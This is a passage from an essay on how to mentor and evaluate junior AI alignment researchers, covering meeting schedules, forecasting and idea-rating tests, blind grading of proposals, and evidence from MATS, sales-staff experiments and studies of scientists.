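A weekly meeting also has more ordinary benefits. The mentor can tell Hana which earlier papers matter and which comparisons a reviewer will ask for, and he looks for flaws that she is too close to the work to see. The meeting also gives her a reason to finish something each week. When Nanda began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

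### The write-up and the next problem

Hana switches to the new idea, repeats the result on a second model and writes it up by week 16. Her draft claims that a change of subject makes the model lose the instruction. A colleague objects that the model may still represent the instruction and just not follow it. Hana has measured only the model's behavior, so she changes "lose" to "stop following". Because she missed this, her mentor keeps the final say over her claims for now. But her mentor can already let her choose a problem, since she has just shown that she can find one.

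To choose a project, she could do as Perez does and write two pages on the problem, why it matters, a possible solution and the experiments, then send them to people whose opinions she respects. At this stage, the most relevant criticism is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. Perez also treats it as a warning sign if each experiment takes more than a day, or if the first one needs a month of preparation.

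Her mentor should let her try an idea he considers mediocre, as long as she can drop it without losing much time. If he vetoes everything he wouldn't have chosen himself, he is still choosing her problems.

### How often to meet

Mentors in the 2026 MATS streams advertise quite different amounts of contact. The examples below come from MATS's autumn page, its *Redwood Research* page and its page on the summer streams. Redwood works on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that works on a theory of how neural networks behave.

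| Stream | Scheduled meetings | Other contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | At least an hour a week with the mentor, with two to three hours not uncommon | About a quarter of a fellow's time goes on collaborating or learning about others' research |
| Redwood Research | 30 to 60 minutes a week | Messages, and daily stand-ups (very short progress meetings) with some mentors |
| Agent foundations, on when people can justifiably trust an AI | An hour alone and a two-hour group meeting each week | |
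| AI control | An hour a week, to go through the fellow's research log | Daily written updates, with replies to questions typically within two days |
| Arthur Conmy, on interpretability | An hour a week, in a group | Fairly frequent unscheduled meetings |
| AI and biosecurity | 30 minutes on Mondays and Thursdays | Replies to quick questions within a day, but no debugging |

MATS fellows normally work 40 hours a week, so an hour a week with a mentor is 2.5% of their time and three hours is 7.5%. The two most theoretical streams offer up to three hours, perhaps because a fellow working on a proof can't use experiments to find her mistakes between meetings. These are the advertised amounts, and mentors may meet their fellows more or less often once the work begins.

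Meeting for an hour a week is reasonable for Hana if she can get quick answers between meetings. If she makes a wrong assumption on Friday and nobody notices until Thursday, she loses most of a week. A three-line daily update makes that less likely and takes her mentor a minute to read. During the first three weeks, two half-hour meetings a week may work better than one long one, since she'll have more small decisions to check.

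### What a research manager can take over

A research manager supports a newcomer's planning and progress so that the mentor can concentrate on the research. MATS has a team of research managers, who meet most fellows every week. *About my Job* describes one manager's work in London in 2025, mostly with fellows on the extension. The manager met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly an hour on follow-up.

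In the meeting, the manager and fellow discuss progress and well-being, set goals for the next week, and work out what the fellow needs from her mentor. Afterwards the manager might comment on a draft, fix a problem with computing resources, or help with a job application. Managers also write progress summaries for mentors, leaving out anything sensitive, and plan for deadlines.

Research managers can also criticise a plan without knowing the field in depth. Asking what the next experiment could change, or why this one comes first, often helps even if the manager couldn't run the experiments themselves. The manager who wrote the account finds it unnatural to push back but thinks it necessary, because too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. Guidance on the research itself still comes mainly from the mentor. Hana's research manager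 might well have noticed that her gains were shrinking, but he probably couldn't have told her that the new result was worth two months.

A newcomer may also tell a research manager things she would hide from her mentor. In a 2023 comment, MATS gave this as one reason to separate support from evaluation. The mentor's endorsement affects whether a fellow gets an extension, so she has a reason not to tell him she has been stuck for two weeks.

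Fellows on the spring 2024 extension saw less of their mentors than they had in the main programme, and found research managers more helpful. But junior fellows were often unsure what to ask for, and MATS concluded that managers should give them more direction. A team without research managers could ask a colleague on another project to meet Hana for half an hour a week, starting with a fixed list of questions.

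### Copying the mentor's mistakes

If a few mentors train many newcomers, and the newcomers pick up their mentors' mistakes along with their judgment, a whole field can end up with the same blind spots. MATS discussed this objection in 2023 and said it tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without assuming the mentor is right.

Some researchers would go further. In 2021 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah published *Research Taste Exercises*, with suggestions from other people. One of them, Christian Szegedy, said that most of his mistakes in research came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, while most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov's only advice to junior researchers was not to listen to their mentors, who have agendas of their own. Graduate school,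 he argued, is the only place where you can fail as often as you need to. (He cheerfully admitted that his advice could be used against itself.)

Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned about survivorship bias. Suppose 100 newcomers persist with ideas their mentors have dismissed, and the mentors are right about 90 of the ideas. The other ten newcomers can truthfully say that their mentor called their best work useless. These ten become well known, so people ask them for advice and hardly ever ask the other 90. Olah added that people differ in scientific maturity, and he suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, although others would thrive.

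Gorbunov's argument is also weaker outside graduate school. A PhD student with five years has time for several failures, but one bad project can use up a twelve-week fellowship. Still, a mentor's experience is least useful for judging ideas unlike anything he has seen, and these include some of the best ideas. When Hana and her mentor disagree about an idea, they could both write down what they expect, and then she could spend a week testing it. She loses only that week if he is right, and a wrong prediction from him would teach them both something about his judgment.

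It can be hard to tell whose judgment is worth imitating. Perez often chooses projects by trying something that looks promising for a few hours or a day, writing up the results and motivation, and using colleagues' reactions to help him decide whether to continue. He says he has no particularly strong intuitions about alignment and relies partly on what other people consider important. One commenter on the interview wrote that Perez was not somebody to copy when choosing projects. The commenter thought his method amounted to doing what seems quick and easy, and would reliably produce papers that people talk about but that somebody else would probably have written anyway.

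Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He thought part of the disagreement was about what holds alignment back. Working quickly on whatever shows results is a good strategy if the field has promising agendas but lacks people to carry them out. If the field lacks good ideas, the strategy mostly adds to work that won't matter. Counting publications can't settle this, since the commenter expects the method to produce plenty of them.

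A newcomer who copies Perez's choice of projects is taking a side in this dispute, perhaps without knowing it. But the commenter criticised only Perez's skill at choosing projects. Hana could learn from Perez how to get a first result in a day, and from someone else which results are worth having. Perez himself thinks a pure bottom-up approach probably works less well for junior researchers, unless a mentor gives them a good direction or feedback on the one they have.

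### Second mentors and rival schools

A second mentor can catch some of the first one's errors. If each is wrong about a fifth of Hana's ideas and their mistakes are unrelated, they'll both be wrong about only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second mentor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, that rises to 10%. So it is better to choose someone from a different team who disagrees with the first mentor about something important. Some ARC fellows work with several mentors, and some projects in the Anthropic stream have co-mentors. When two mentors disagree, a newcomer may try to please both by running both sets of experiments. The Anthropic stream's rule that the primary mentor decides at milestones should help prevent this.

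Newcomers can also learn from rival schools of research without a second mentor. Olah suggests finding a neighbouring school with quite different taste, making the strongest case for its view, and working out why you agree or disagree. He also suggests asking how your own community's taste has been wrong in the past few years. Hana's mentor could answer that question in front of her, as Nanda did publicly when he criticised his own earlier papers. In 2023 MATS invited seminar speakers with opposing views and tried to mix the streams in its housing and discussion groups.

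A newcomer can spend a few months working with researchers from another school of thought. Perez has seen people learn a great deal from working with researchers who hold strong and controversial views, such as Dan Hendrycks, because they came to understand how that person thinks. Others have worked with Perez, disagreed with how he does research, and moved to a research direction they preferred.

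### Other ways it goes wrong

The newcomer may come to depend on her mentor, bringing him questions without suggesting answers and stopping work when he goes on holiday. He can answer each question by asking what she would do if he were away, and from about week 10 he can skip an occasional meeting and see what she decides. Otherwise the problem may not show until the support ends. After the spring 2024 extension, some MATS alumni who lacked collaborators, a research direction or funding felt stuck. Dependence on a mentor doesn't explain all of this, but an apprenticeship should have taught them to choose a direction.

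Sometimes the newcomer and her mentor want to study different things. Olah has talked to PhD students who bend their interests to suit an adviser and end up with compromises that make poor research. This can happen even when the adviser says he supports whatever they choose, because it is hard to pursue something that nobody around you is excited about. Olah recommends either moving to a better environment or temporarily adopting the group's interests and trying to show good taste within them. He generally favours moving once someone has a direction they are excited about. Several MATS fellows have changed mentors partway through for this reason. Changing teams is harder for a hire, so her manager should ask about her interests before assigning six months of work.

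A mentor may also be too busy to read what the newcomer writes. He then comments only on her summary in the meeting, which leaves out the mistakes she hasn't noticed, or asks questions that her document already answers. Some mentors promise more than a meeting, such as Luca Righetti and Seth Donoughe, who advertise detailed comments on drafts in their MATS stream. A busier mentor can read Hana's log with her during the meeting, as the AI control mentor does. If he can't do even that for three weeks in a row, he should ask a colleague to take over as her main mentor.

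## Testing whether a newcomer's judgment has improved

After six months, Hana's mentor hardly ever disagrees with her any more. He is sure this means her judgment has improved, but any of three changes could explain it.

- Agreement: her opinions are closer to his.
- Accuracy: she predicts better how experiments will turn out.
- Quality: her finished work is better, according to people who don't know who wrote it.

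A mentor's overall evaluation, which some employers would like in a standard form, tends to mix all three.

A newcomer can learn to agree with her mentor more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose that in her first month Hana and her mentor each predict whether 20 experiments will work. They agree about 10 of them, and each is right about 12. In her sixth month they predict the results of 20 new experiments and agree about 18, but each is still right about only 12. Her mentor doubts that anything found in a small model will hold in a large one, and Hana has learned to doubt it too, including in the cases where it does hold. They were both wrong about three experiments in the first month and seven in the sixth, so she has become less useful to him as a second opinion.

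The quality of a newcomer's work can also change when their judgment hasn't. A write-up may be excellent because the mentor chose a good problem or because an AI agent did the hard part, and a well-judged project can end in a dull negative result. The team ultimately cares about finished work, but its quality is hard to trace to any one decision.

### Rating a list of ideas

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests that a newcomer write a list of research ideas and ask a mentor she respects to rate each from 1 to 10. She thinks over the ratings, and then she and the mentor discuss any she still disagrees with. Olah treats the rating as a quick proxy for carrying out the idea.

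This is a teaching exercise, and it needs a few changes to work as a test. Hana should rate the ideas too, and neither should see the other's ratings until both have finished. They need new ideas each time, because she will remember what he said about the old ones. About half the ideas should come from other people, because as Hana gets better, her own may all be sevens and eights, which are hard for anyone to rank.

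They should compare the order of the ideas and ignore the scores themselves, since her mentor may simply be harsher. Suppose Hana gives three ideas 8, 6 and 3, and he gives the same ideas 5, 7 and 2. They disagree about which of the top two is better but agree that both beat the last, so they agree on two pairs out of three. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and someone rating at random would agree with him on about half. (The pairs overlap, so 45 of them are worth much less than 45 separate comparisons.)

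Two additions make the result easier to interpret. First, Hana's mentor can rate five of the old ideas again two months later, without looking at his earlier scores. If he agrees with himself on only 70% of pairs, Hana can't be expected to agree with him on 90%. Second, someone from a different team can rate the ideas too. If Hana's agreement with her mentor rises but her agreement with the outsider doesn't, she has probably learned little beyond his preferences.

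All of this still measures agreement. Olah also suggests checking your ideas against reality by watching for other people to try them and comparing their results with what you expected. It can be annoying to see someone else publish your idea, but you learn how it turned out without having to test it yourself. Hana should keep her old lists so she can make these comparisons.

### Scoring predictions

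Hana already writes down predictions in her starter projects and pairing sessions. To score them, she needs to state a probability for each one and an outcome that nobody can argue about later, such as "there is a 30% chance that the classifier beats the simple rule by at least five percentage points on 500 new conversations".

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Hana says 90% and the event happens, the gap is 0.1 and she scores 0.01. If it doesn't, the gap is 0.9 and she scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If Hana believes 70%, she expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 90%.

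Here are twelve invented forecasts from her first two months and twelve from her last two.

| Period | Her forecast | Times she gave it | Times it happened | Squared gaps, added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 90% | 5 | 3 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| Early | 70% | 4 | 2 | 2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.16 |
| Early | 20% | 3 | 1 | 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.72 |
| Late | 80% | 4 | 3 | 3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.76 |
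| Late | 60% | 4 | 3 | 3 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.36 = 0.84 |
| Late | 20% | 4 | 1 | 1 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.76 |

Her early score is 3.53/12, or 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50%. Her late score is 2.36/12, or 0.20, which is better. She appears to have become less overconfident and more accurate.

But twelve forecasts are weak evidence of improvement. If two of the late 80% forecasts that came true had failed instead, her late score would be 0.30 and the improvement would be gone. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 0.13 worse to 0.32 better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, she would need about 130 forecasts in each period. At five a week, both periods together would take a year.

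The scores could also be misleading if the late experiments were easier to predict, and always answering 50% may be too weak a comparison. If 80% of the team's experiments work, someone who always says 80% scores 0.16 and beats Hana without knowing anything about the individual experiments.

A team can keep a file of old, unpublished experiments whose results Hana hasn't heard. She forecasts a random half of them when she arrives and the other half six months later, so the two sets are equally difficult on average. She gets the answers immediately because the experiments are already finished. Twenty forecasts each time are still too few to judge Hana, but if ten newcomers do the same, the team has 200 forecasts each time and can see whether its newcomers generally improve.

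The share of Hana's experiments that "work" also depends partly on how ambitious her thresholds are. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents proposed small experiments, chose a threshold for each and forecast whether the result would pass it. Four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and three AI reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of the proposals had a threshold of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of eight and failed. Hana and her mentor should agree on each threshold before either of them gives a probability.

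Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reran 24 machine learning experiments nine times each. It estimated that someone who knew every experiment's true average result would still be off by at least a third as much as someone who guessed that the score wouldn't change from the last run.

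Good forecasts don't guarantee good choices either, since Hana could score very well by running only experiments with obvious results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured choices more directly. They gave 24 experts and a range of AI models fixed research problems, had a separate AI agent write all the code, and measured how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. The average expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, which is far too much for testing one newcomer. But a mentor could give Hana a problem the team has already solved, let an agent write the code, and count how many runs she needs.

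He should also watch how she does it. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Watching her work tests how well she runs a project, but not whether she can choose one.

### Are mentors accurate enough to be the standard?

Measuring how closely Hana agrees with her mentor is of little use if he can't predict which ideas will work, and the evidence on how well experts make such predictions is not encouraging.

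Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts in natural language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). Taking only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but that overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones using their scores on the same pairs. A language model they had trained on the results of earlier papers got 64.4%.

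The experts sided with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people flipping coins would side with theirs about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so the experts agreed only a little more than chance would produce.

This doesn't show that experts know nothing, because with 45 pairs, 48.9% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also chose these pairs to be challenging, and the experts spent only nine minutes on each, reading summaries of methods they hadn't worked on. Hana's mentor knows his own data and code much better than that, but familiarity doesn't make predictions reliable. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments, even though the person running each experiment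 was one of its forecasters.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, asked how expert ratings of a research idea change once someone has carried it out. They randomly assigned 43 NLP ideas, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI model, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours on each and wrote a short paper. Experts had rated the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the finished projects.

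| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 → 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 → 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas looked better at first but lost their lead once people tried them. For a mentor, it matters more that experts' expectations barely predicted which human ideas would work, even though those ideas' average effectiveness score stayed almost the same.

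Si and colleagues found that experts rating an untested idea often assumed the method would work. After seeing the experiments, reviewers nearly always discussed the results, and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had raised before. Hana's mentor can get some of the same effect by asking what each idea would be worth if the method made no difference.

With so few ideas, the correlations are very imprecise, and the true value behind the 0.16 could easily be moderately positive. The before and after ratings also came from different people, which would lower the correlations even if everyone had reasonable judgment. All the ideas were about prompting techniques.

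Experts may at least know when to trust their own predictions. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts correctly predicted the results of natural science experiments only about 20% of the time. But they were right about 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered infeasible to predict. If alignment mentors are similar, they should state their confidence in each rating, and Hana should worry much more about disagreeing with a rating when the mentor is confident in it.

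### How far this carries over to alignment

Wen and Si both studied ideas tested by a comparison on a benchmark or something close to it. Many alignment experiments are similar, such as comparing two defences against jailbreaks, and six of the ideas in Si's study were about safety. For questions like these, there is no obvious reason to think alignment mentors predict much better than NLP experts, so Hana should use the experiment's result as the standard, not her mentor's opinion.

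The results apply much less well to choosing problems. The value of studying how models forget instructions depends partly on what future systems will be like, which can't be settled with a benchmark. Nobody has measured how accurately alignment researchers judge such choices, and doing so would take years.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored AI-written proposals on their own, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, when chance is 50%. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But for the minority of judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, agreement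 was 68%. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score, including pairs of proposals on different questions, raised that to 77%.

The proposals all came from one AI system, so they may have been unusually similar in quality. Even so, if experienced researchers agree this little, Hana's scores can be close to her mentor's and still differ from other researchers' scores. Baig and colleagues also found that some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, so it makes sense to discuss a surprising score before learning from it.

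A mentor's rating is a poor standard for judging problem choice, but there isn't a better one available in time. A team can improve on it by having two or three people rate the ideas separately and record how confident they are, then giving the most weight to the ideas that all of them feel sure about.

### Blind grading of proposals

Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety programmes, hired a new alignment team in 2026 using a work test that is easy to adapt. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal. Applicants explained a gap in current AI safety research, how they would approach it and how they would get the results to the people who need them. The team graded the proposals without knowing who had written them. Its research lead thought the work test and references were the most informative parts of hiring, and interviews mostly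 helped to judge fit.

That is an employer's impression soon after hiring, before anyone could compare scores with later research. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned MATS analysis whose authorship is unconfirmed, covers 393 applicants who took a similar test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. A randomly chosen applicant whom mentors had ranked for a place scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one 63% of the time. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade on the test and 12% of those with the bottom grade. These figures show only a modest link between test scores and mentors' preferences, which are themselves a form of agreement.

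The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI had an average score of 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 in the top grade. So a good written proposal may be weak evidence of its author's judgment unless the team controls how she used AI. Hana's team could ban AI and watch her work, or let her use the same tools both times and question her about the proposal afterwards.

To measure improvement, Hana should write one proposal when she arrives and another six months later, each in four hours on a question she hasn't seen. Two or three people outside her project should wait until both are written, then grade them together, mixed in with other people's proposals and without names or dates. If they graded the first in January and the second in July, a rise from 3 to 4 might only mean that they had become more generous. She may still do better the second time because she knows the format, so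 it helps to give her a short practice proposal before the first one. With several newcomers, the team should also vary which question comes first, in case one is easier.

Arcadia kept its test private so that future applicants couldn't prepare for it. A team that reuses its questions has the same problem, since newcomers talk to each other.

### A six-month schedule

| When | What Hana does | What others do | Mentor's time |
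| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | Forecasts 20 old experiments and writes a four-hour proposal | Her mentor prepares 40 old experiments, and a colleague stores the proposal unread | 2 hours |
| Every week | Makes five forecasts about current experiments | Her mentor forecasts the same five without seeing hers | 5 minutes |
| Weeks 4, 14 and 24 | Rates ten fresh ideas | Her mentor and someone from another team rate them separately, then her mentor discusses the biggest differences with her | 1 hour each |
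| Week 26 | Forecasts the other 20 old experiments and writes a second proposal | Outside graders score both proposals blind, and her mentor goes through all the results with her | 1 hour |

This takes about eight hours of the mentor's time, and most of it is also teaching. Hana's weekly forecasts total only 65 in each half of the period, so the change in her accuracy will still be uncertain. But they also show how her mentor scores on the same questions. If he does no better than her, he should stop treating her disagreements with him as mistakes. If she agrees with him much more by week 26 but her forecast accuracy and blind grades haven't changed, she needs a second mentor more than another six months with the first.

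## Does working with a mentor teach judgment better than reading?

If Hana's forecasts and blind grades both improve over six months, her judgment is probably better, but her mentor still can't tell how much he contributed, because she has also read sixty papers, fixed hundreds of her own bugs and learned from colleagues. Isolating the effect of mentoring would require comparing newcomers who had a mentor with similar newcomers who didn't.

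### The trial that would settle it

A convincing trial might take 189 newcomers who already know the basics and randomly assign 63 to each of three groups for twelve weeks.

- Reading: papers, courses and written accounts of how projects went, with exercises such as predicting a paper's results before looking at them.
- Unguided projects: the newcomers choose and run their own research without a mentor.
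- Mentored projects: the newcomers do research and meet a mentor for an hour a week.

All three groups work the same hours with the same AI tools. Everyone takes the same tests before the twelve weeks, right after them and a year later. The tests could include forecasting the results of old experiments, writing a research proposal, and running an assigned project while an AI agent writes the code. The graders shouldn't know who was in which group, and shouldn't have mentored any of the participants.

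A mentored project differs from reading in two ways, since the newcomer does research and somebody comments on it. The unguided group makes it possible to separate the two effects. Suppose the average scores are 50 for reading, 52 for unguided projects and 60 for mentored ones. Doing research has then added two points and mentoring eight. If the scores are 50, 59 and 60, doing research has added nine points and mentoring only one, and the mentors could have spent their time on something else. A trial without the unguided group would find a ten-point gap in both cases.

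The analysis also has to include everyone who started. If a third of the readers get bored and quit, the ones who stay will be unusually keen, and their average will make reading look more effective than it is.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the true difference between two groups, in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For half a standard deviation, *n* is 15.68/0.25, or about 63. For 0.3 standard deviations it is 174. Testing people beforehand helps, because if their first and last scores have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first score cuts the required number by 36% (0.6²), from 63 to about 40.

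Nobody seems to have run a trial like this in alignment. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) consider it impossible to randomly assign students to mentors in real life because doing so may harm the students' careers. That objection is weaker for fellowships, which already turn most people away. According to an unsigned analysis of admissions at MATS, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. It could have pooled the waiting list with the last 63 people to get offers, drawn lots for those 63 places, and tested both groups a year later. This would compare mentoring with whatever people do when they don't get in, rather than with a reading course. But any difference would be due to the programme or to chance, not to who was chosen.

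### What alignment programmes have measured

MATS has published the most data. Its 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% said it was the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the rest said the most valuable part was the other fellows.

The fellows also estimated how much they had improved on ten-point scales, reporting average gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill and 1.35 in research taste. They thought they had gained less in taste than in knowledge, some of which they could have got from reading, but nobody tested whether their estimates were accurate.

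For *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, MATS later asked alumni what difference the programme had made to their publications. Ten percent said it had brought publication forward by more than six months and another 14% by one to six months, while 8% said the quality was "much higher" as a result. This is a better question than how much they enjoyed the programme, but alumni can only guess what they would have done otherwise. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a recruiting post, claims that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security.

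An unsigned analysis covers a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The CV and the reference got 51 mentions in total, and both can get someone a job without making them a better researcher. About 36% of respondents from the two newest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with about 77% from the older ones, presumably because papers take time. Alumni chose whether to reply, so the successful ones are probably overrepresented.

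Across all cohorts of the Anthropic Fellows Program, over 65% of fellows have produced papers, and the most recent fellows may still be working on theirs. A University of Chicago listing puts the share at over 80%, but that figure covers only one early cohort. Anthropic also reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety.

### Why these figures can't separate teaching from selection

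A programme could get all of these impressive results without teaching anyone anything. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and 200 of the applicants are strong. With or without the programme, strong applicants have a 60% chance of getting an alignment job within a year, and the others have a 10% chance. The programme teaches its fellows nothing, but it chooses them well, so 40 of the 50 are strong.

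| | Strong | Others | Get a job within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fellows | 40 | 10 | 24 + 1 = 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Rejected applicants | 160 | 790 | 96 + 79 = 175 of 950 (18%) |

Fellows are nearly three times as likely as rejected applicants to get a job, entirely because of the selection effect.

Real programmes are very selective. For winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, and 40% of those accepted had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of all applicants. More recently, MATS has also tested some applicants' research taste, and mentors tended to prefer those who did well. Many fellows therefore arrive with some of the judgment the programme is meant to teach.

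Fellows' ratings of their mentors don't solve this problem, because fellows can't compare the program with what they would have done otherwise. When MATS asked its winter fellows what that would probably have been, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said alignment research with one.

Mentors' ratings of fellows have other weaknesses. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, from the same unsigned analysis, examines mentors' separate scores for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. A single factor explained 60–80% of the variation, so mentors were mostly recording how good they thought a fellow was overall. This makes it hard to tell from a high score whether a fellow's judgment improved or just her coding. A single evaluation also doesn't show how good she was when she arrived.

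Fellows write papers with their mentors, so the papers show what the two can do together. Hiring has a further problem as evidence of learning, because Anthropic watches its fellows work for four months before deciding whom to employ. That would help the company choose good employees even if the fellows learned nothing.

Selection could still explain a lot even though application data predicts mentors' ratings poorly. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, also from the unsigned MATS analysis, this data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts, but those figures cover only people who got in. Height probably predicts little about who scores most in a professional basketball league, because nearly everyone there is tall, yet it matters a great deal for getting in. Applications also leave out qualities such as persistence, which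 mentors may pick up on in an interview. The low figures are better evidence that MATS would lose little by drawing lots among borderline applicants than that selection is unreliable.

### Two experiments with sales staff

The best randomised evidence on learning from colleagues comes from call centres. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at an American firm whose staff sell television, phone and internet packages to people who call in. The researchers paired each of more than 650 salespeople with a randomly chosen colleague. For four weeks, some pairs met briefly each week to talk through their hardest call, ask each other for advice and write the advice down, and they could continue over a free lunch. Other pairs could win a prize for raising their joint sales, some had both the meetings and the prize, and some had neither.

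People in the meetings group sold over 15% more on average, and the gain lasted for at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. An earlier draft by Sandvik and colleagues has more detail. During the four weeks, revenue per call rose by 24% with meetings and 13% with prizes, but the effect of prizes disappeared once the prizes stopped. That suggests the prizes made people try harder while the meetings taught them something. Salespeople improved more when their partner was a high performer, and high performers improved only when paired with each other. More than 70% of the pairs who met wrote down specific advice, such as which products to sell together. These pairs gained more than those who wrote only things like "stay positive", although the team treats this comparison as exploratory.

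The salespeople already knew who the best sellers were and expected to learn from them, but they mostly hadn't asked. One described an "intimidation factor". Scheduled meetings avoided this problem, which is a reason for Hana's mentor to set a weekly time instead of telling her to drop by whenever she likes.

The partners in that experiment were ordinary colleagues. The same researchers later studied mentors in *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, a 2019 experiment with 591 new sales staff. All of the new hires trained for two weeks by attending lectures and listening to other people's calls. In 21 of the 52 training classes, the firm then gave about half of the hires a mentor without asking whether they wanted one. The mentors were experienced colleagues with no authority over the new hires, and each pair was supposed to meet for 30 minutes a week for four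 weeks.

The mentored hires brought in 19% more revenue per day over their first two months than those without a mentor, and about 45% of the effect persisted through their first six months. This study is the closest here to the comparison that matters for Hana, because everyone had the lectures and examples, and some also had up to two hours with someone who could answer their questions.

In the other 31 classes, the firm first asked the new hires whether they were interested in having a mentor. Of the 83% who said yes, the firm randomly chose 57% to get one. Mentoring had no effect on their sales.

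The difference between the two versions is partly due to who volunteered. The 17% who declined brought in 23–30% less revenue than volunteers who didn't get a mentor. In the mandatory classes, the hires most similar to those who declined gained the most from mentoring. Who volunteered explains only about a third of the difference. The rest may have to do with how seriously people took the programme, since pairs in the mandatory classes were more likely to meet.

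The volunteers are also a real example of the selection effect. If the firm had given a mentor to every volunteer and compared them with the people who declined, the mentored group would have sold 30–43% more (100/77 to 100/70). A manager would have credited the programme with that difference, when its true effect on the volunteers was about zero.

Fellows choose to apply and tend to be strong, so they may gain less from mentoring than weaker applicants would have. A team can avoid part of this selection problem by giving every hire a mentor, not just those who ask for one.

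There are good reasons not to apply the 19% figure to research. Salespeople take dozens of calls a week and know at the end of each whether they made the sale, so it's clear whose advice is worth having. Much of what they exchange is practical knowledge, such as what to do when a customer fails a credit check. An alignment mentor can pass on that kind of knowledge too, but can pass on good judgment about ideas only if they have it, and experts have a poor record of predicting which ideas will work.

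### Evidence from scientists' careers

Studies of scientists measure something closer to research judgment, but it is harder to tell what caused the differences they find.

In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (2019), Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed 336 American biology students through the first four years of their PhDs. Every year each student submitted a piece of scientific writing that nobody else had edited. Two raters, who didn't know whose work it was, scored it on twelve skills. Hana's mentor cares about several of these, including choosing controls, drawing conclusions that the results support and considering other explanations.

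About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years. Another 13% got worse and then recovered. Roughly half stayed about the same or declined slightly, even though all the students were doing research under a supervisor. The students submitted different kinds of documents in different years, which may have hidden some progress, but the results are still a reason not to assume that people learn judgment just by being in a lab.

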